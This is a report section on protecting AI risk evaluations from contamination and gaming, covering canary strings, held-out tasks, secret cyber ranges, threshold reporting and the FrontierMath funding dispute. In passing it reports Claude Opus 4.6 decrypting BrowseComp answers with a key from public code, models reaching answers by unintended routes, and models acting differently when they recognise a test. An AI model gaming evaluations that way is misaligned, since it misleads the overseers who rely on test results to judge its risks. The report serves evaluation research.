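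A company that acts on a forecast instead of waiting for a test result can prepare safeguards before it has built the dangerous model, which is what Anthropic wanted from its early triggers in 2023. But outsiders can't rerun a forecast as they can a test. Anthropic's wording also leaves open whether its current models had crossed the threshold, which was the point METR had raised about the July models.

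Anthropic has to warn investors about risks in a securities filing, but its forecast that AI will double the company's rate of progress may also give them a reason to buy shares. Outsiders can check the forecast in 2027 by measuring how fast Anthropic's models improve, provided they have tests that those models haven't already saturated.

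## Ways to keep risk tests from becoming targets

A test will stay useful until 2027 only if it holds up for a year in which developers may train on it or tune their models to it. Test makers have been working on this problem since at least 2022, first by asking developers to leave test files out of their training data and later by keeping the tasks from developers altogether.

### Markers and locked files

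A canary string is a long, unique marker that test makers put in every file of a test. A developer can search its training data for the marker and delete any document that contains it. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* traces the practice to BIG-bench, a 2022 collection of tasks for language models. The makers of many later tests included BIG-bench's marker in their own markers, so that a developer already filtering for BIG-bench would also remove the new test, even without having heard of it.

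Canary strings take almost no effort to add, but they work only if developers filter out the documents that contain them. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (October 2024) reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4-base could reproduce the BIG-bench canary string, which is far too long to guess. GPT-4-base also recited large parts of the code for four of 19 tasks. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 later reproduced the string too.

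A model that can reproduce a benchmark's canary string has not necessarily seen the tests, because people also paste the string into blog posts about evaluation. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* concluded that Google had probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data. But Google deliberately doesn't filter by canary string. According to a commenter on *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* with direct knowledge of Gemini, Google searches for the benchmark questions themselves, which also catches copies that have lost the string. This helps with a test like GPQA, whose questions other organisations have printed in full. Google can only search for tests it knows about, though, and the commenter would have preferred to use both methods.

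After its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI advised test makers to protect their files with passwords. A password keeps web crawlers from collecting the files for training data, but anyone who has it can repost the contents. It also fails if the key is easy to find. The Decoder's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes how the model decrypted the answers to BrowseComp, a test of web research, with a key from the test's public code. Leaked answers had little effect on the published score. After improving its checks, Anthropic found three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, and marking them wrong lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

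### Private tasks

A held-out set is a group of test items that the test maker keeps private so that nobody can train on them. It also helps reveal contamination, because a model that does much better on the public items has probably learned some of them.

A held-out test set protects a headline score only if the score is measured on that set. SWE-bench Pro and Humanity's Last Exam both have held-out sets, but these did little to limit the headline scores. OpenAI chose to report its SWE-bench Pro results on the 731 public tasks, which it later audited.

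ARC Prize, which runs a contest in abstract reasoning puzzles, reports record scores only on tasks it has not made public. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) divides the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 into 400 public training tasks, 120 "semi-private" tasks and 120 fully private ones. The semi-private tasks can still leak, because ARC Prize has to send them to the developer's computers to test a commercial model.

ARC Prize requires zero-data-retention agreements from every company whose models it tests. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that under such an agreement, the developer keeps neither the prompts nor the model's responses after processing a request. METR requires the same for its private tasks, so before testing an open model, it has to find a reliable hosting company that offers zero retention.

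This protection now conflicts with another safety measure. Under *Covered Models*, Anthropic must keep prompts and responses for its strongest models for at least 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic says some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under those terms, so the public got no verified ARC score for one of the most capable models on sale.

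Anthropic has since offered some business customers a temporary exemption for internal applications, but this may not cover outside testers. In August 2026 OpenAI decided to keep offering zero data retention for its frontier models, and previewed a system meant to detect misuse across several interactions under that policy. If the system works, developers will be able to monitor their users and still protect other people's tests.

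METR also guards against tuning its own setup to the test tasks. It uses a small development set to choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures, then runs the model on a separate, larger test set. A scaffold that did well on the development tasks by luck is unlikely to repeat that luck on the test set. In the main run, the model attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 attempts in all. In theory this takes a day, but METR often has to restart runs or repair tasks.

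Evaluators who test a model before its release must also keep it secret, because developers won't share unreleased models with people who might talk about them. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only staff evaluating a model can see its output. New employees practise deflecting questions in mock interviews.

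These rules also limit what METR's staff can tell the public. Staff may not use private information to comment on a developer, and outside official communications they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to doing a given task. An evaluator who saw something alarming in an unreleased model would have to raise the warning through official channels.

### Fresh problems

Evaluators can test a model on problems newer than the model itself, since these can't be in its training data. OpenAI did this when it rebuilt ExploitBench from recent browser flaws.

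Mathematicians tried a stricter version in a project called First Proof. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that ten researchers each supplied a problem they had solved but not published. In a February trial, anyone could try the problems with any AI system, and the organisers couldn't tell whether people had helped the AI. In June the organisers ran four systems themselves and had 30 mathematicians check the answers. The best system, from ETH Zurich, solved six.

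Checking the proofs was expensive. Scientific American reports that the organisers paid the graders, who met at Harvard for two days. Some proofs were on the borderline between acceptable and flawed, and the decision on a single problem could change a score by ten percentage points. The organisers also required publicly available models, which excluded the unreleased version of Claude Mythos. The problems can be used for only one such test. Castelvecchi notes that companies that had stayed out would probably try them informally once First Proof had published them.

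Another way to prevent leaked answers is to ask questions that nobody has answered. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 mathematical conjectures that were open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proof, so grading needs no answer key. The budget is $300 per problem, or $20,400 in total. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%).

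The closest equivalent in cybersecurity is asking a model to find unknown flaws in real software, as OpenAI's expert testers did with Astra. No developer can train on those answers either, but the tester can't safely publish the details until someone has fixed the flaws. Until then, outsiders have to take the most relevant evidence on trust.

### Secret ranges and threshold decisions

The UK AI Security Institute describes its cyber ranges in general terms and publishes how far each model got, but withholds the contents that a developer would need to build a copy for training. The published results can still be informative. *How good is Mythos?* used the step counts to argue that the first complete solution of a 32-step range was a smaller advance than it sounded, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already completed 28 steps in its best attempt.

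Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, remained credible because it was kept secret, but it was no longer difficult for the Astra models. Such a range takes months to build, so a government that wants to keep testing models this way needs to start on the next one before it publishes results from the last.

Developers can also publish a decision instead of a score. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached its CB-1 threshold for biological and chemical weapons but not CB-2. Readers cannot use such a statement to rank models by small differences, so a developer gains little publicity from a small improvement.

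Reporting scores in wide bands can keep a numerical test from becoming a target. If a tester reports only whether a score is below 30, between 30 and 60, or above 60, a developer has no reason to push a model from 40 to 50. But the developer still has a strong reason to care whether the model scores 59 or 61, and may prefer 59 if the upper band triggers costly safeguards. Someone other than the developer should therefore run the test when a model's score is likely to be near a threshold.

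Reporting only the decision also hides how close the result was. Anthropic partly made up for this by calling its CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". METR's dispute with Anthropic over whether to write "below two" or "roughly two" shows how much such wording can matter. There is no good evidence yet that threshold reporting makes developers train less for a test, since most of them still publish exact scores.

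### Promises, and the FrontierMath affair

The easiest protection for a developer to offer is a promise not to train on a test, but even an honest developer may be wrong about what is in its data. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) gives the example of OpenAI, which reported GPT-4's results on a set of programming-contest problems as free of contamination. An outsider then found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. The paper argues that developers should publish how much of each test overlaps with their training data, which would give outsiders more evidence than a promise does.

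FrontierMath is an example of how badly people can react to an informal promise when they learn of it late. Epoch AI announced this very hard mathematics test in November 2024. Most of its problems would take a specialist hours, and some would take days. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, more than 60 mathematicians contributed, and most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work. They had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems.

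OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned held-out set. Epoch AI needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and asked for it before the November announcement, but received it only ahead of the launch of OpenAI's o3 model on December 20. That day, OpenAI said o3 had scored over 25% on FrontierMath. Epoch AI acknowledged OpenAI's support in a new version of its paper, but did not explain that OpenAI owned the problems and could see most of the solutions.

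In January 2025, the LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* drew attention to the arrangement, and Fortune (2025) soon described "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the organisation had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for transparency. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the material.

Some commenters wanted OpenAI to promise in writing not to train on the problems. One of the mathematicians doubted that this would help, because nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept the promise. Others pointed out that OpenAI could benefit from the problems without training on them. With the answers, it could score dozens of small experimental models and keep the changes that worked, while rivals without the problems could not. OpenAI denied having used the data to guide the development of o1 or o3, but outsiders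 could not confirm that either.

The held-out set was not ready when o3 launched. Besiroglu's first reply suggested that it already existed, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician wrote that it was still in development. He personally believed OpenAI's score, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it finished its own evaluation. Epoch AI then announced that it was finalising 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions.

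Independent testing soon proved useful. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI's o3* that Epoch AI published its own findings on April 18, after OpenAI had released the model. The released version scored about 10%. *Nobody's Perfect* quotes Epoch AI's possible explanations: OpenAI may have used a better scaffold, more computing power for each answer or a different selection of problems. None of these involves leaked answers, but the released model still scored lower than a customer would have expected from the December result.

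Epoch AI now states exactly what OpenAI can see of FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares the two parts of the test. Tier 4 is a later set of even harder problems.

| GPT-5.4 Pro's score | Problems whose solutions OpenAI has | Held-out problems |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. In Tiers 1–3, only a gap of about 15 points or more would have been clear evidence that access had helped, so the held-out set is too small to rule out a modest advantage. OpenAI also has the statements of those 53 problems, and a company with good mathematicians could work out some of the answers. In Tier 4, where OpenAI has no access to the held-out problems, the model did better on them, as an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, had done. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that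 GPT-5 Pro solved eight of the 48 problems at least once, including five that were held out.

The scores therefore give little reason to think that OpenAI cheated. The damage was to Epoch AI's reputation and to the mathematicians, some of whom might not have taken part if they had known. Independent funding would have been expensive but possible. A commenter on the LessWrong post used Epoch AI's job advertisements to estimate that the test had cost between $400,000 and $2 million.

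### Measures that are harder to optimise for

A new benchmark can no longer be text-only, short, easy to grade and harder for models than for human experts, all at once, according to a May 2026 Epoch AI newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Giving up easy grading makes a test harder to train on, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and cheap grader.

Expert graders also catch things a program would miss. In First Proof, a team member noticed that several solutions to one problem copied phrases line by line from an earlier paper without citing it. OpenAI uses trained reviewers for GDPval, a test whose tasks come from professionals in each field, and calls the approach "resource-intensive, but increasingly necessary". METR also relies on its researchers' judgment to grade the open-ended tasks it added in November 2026. A developer could still train a model to please expert reviewers,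 but would have to pay for many more reviews or build an automatic judge that agrees with the reviewers.

Trials with people measure something closer to the actual risk, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. But they are slow, and they can become unreliable when people come to depend on AI. In early 2026, METR called its own randomised trials of programmers unreliable. Some programmers withheld tasks, and many now ran several AI agents at once, so the time they spent on any one task was no longer a useful measure. METR is considering automated analysis of the agents' transcripts as a replacement.

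Withheld tasks are probably less of a problem in biology trials, since few volunteers have a virology project that they would be unwilling to do slowly. But developers have to recruit people with the right level of training, and testers can't let anyone carry out the most dangerous steps.

Data from real use is the hardest to optimise for, because improving it means changing what happens in the world. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a tool that tracks software flaws reported since 2022. Reports of serious flaws rose sharply around the time Anthropic gave selected companies access to Claude Mythos Preview. Some of that rise may come from people looking harder or from changes in reporting. The data also arrives after people have begun using a model, too late to inform the decision to release it.

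None of these measures stops a model from behaving differently when it recognises a test. METR is working on more realistic simulations and on ways to detect when a model is reasoning about being tested, but it doesn't know whether sufficiently realistic simulations are feasible.

### The case for openness

Keeping a test secret protects its answers but also hides its mistakes. Outside researchers could find the faulty tasks in SWE-bench and the disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read them. FrontierMath stayed mostly private, and in June 2026, 19 months after announcing it, Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

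Model rankings stayed similar after the corrections, but every model's score rose because the old errors had made the test look harder than it was. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* estimated how many problems current models could solve given many more attempts. Eight months later, Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected Tiers 1–3. Models had improved greatly in between, but some of the problems that had seemed out of reach must have had wrong reference answers. A similar error in a weapons test could lead a developer to release a dangerous model.

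Better auditing tools weaken this argument somewhat. OpenAI found that AI agents can now check prompts, tests and failed attempts at a scale that used to be impractical, so the owner of a private test can find many faults without publishing it. But the owner has to be willing to look for embarrassing errors, while an outside researcher can build a reputation by finding them.

Test makers can also publish a sample of their tasks. Epoch AI has released 12 of FrontierMath's 338 remaining problems, and METR has published about 15% of its time-horizon tasks. A sample lets outsiders judge the tasks' style and difficulty, but 12 problems are too few to estimate an error rate. A random sample of 12 would contain about five faulty problems if 42% of the test were faulty, but more than half of such samples would contain none if the rate were 5%.

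The public also needs numbers it can compare. If each developer chose which results to release, they would tend to leave out models with disappointing scores. METR's policy is to publish its estimate for a model once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. It doesn't promise to test every model, but it doesn't withhold results for being flattering or alarming, which makes its chart more trustworthy than a launch table.

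### Matching the protection to the purpose

Secrecy matters most for tests meant to trigger safeguards. The developer should not own or see the tasks, and the tester should replace them often and develop its scaffold on separate tasks. The tester should publish whether the model crossed the threshold and how close the decision was, but give the exact score only to the people responsible for the safeguards. Because a low score lets a developer go without precautions, a second team with full access should look for faults that make tasks impossible. This arrangement will cost more than a public benchmark, and somebody other than the developer should control the money.

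A test meant to inform the public can be much more open. It needs exact scores, the same conditions for every model and a published sample large enough for outsiders to estimate the error rate. The headline score should come from the held-out tasks, and the test's makers should publish every result they trust. Developers will eventually train for the test, so its makers also need to set a date for replacing it. The new version could reuse some tasks retired from a secret test, as long as they don't teach anyone how to do harm. Outsiders could then check how good the secret test had been.
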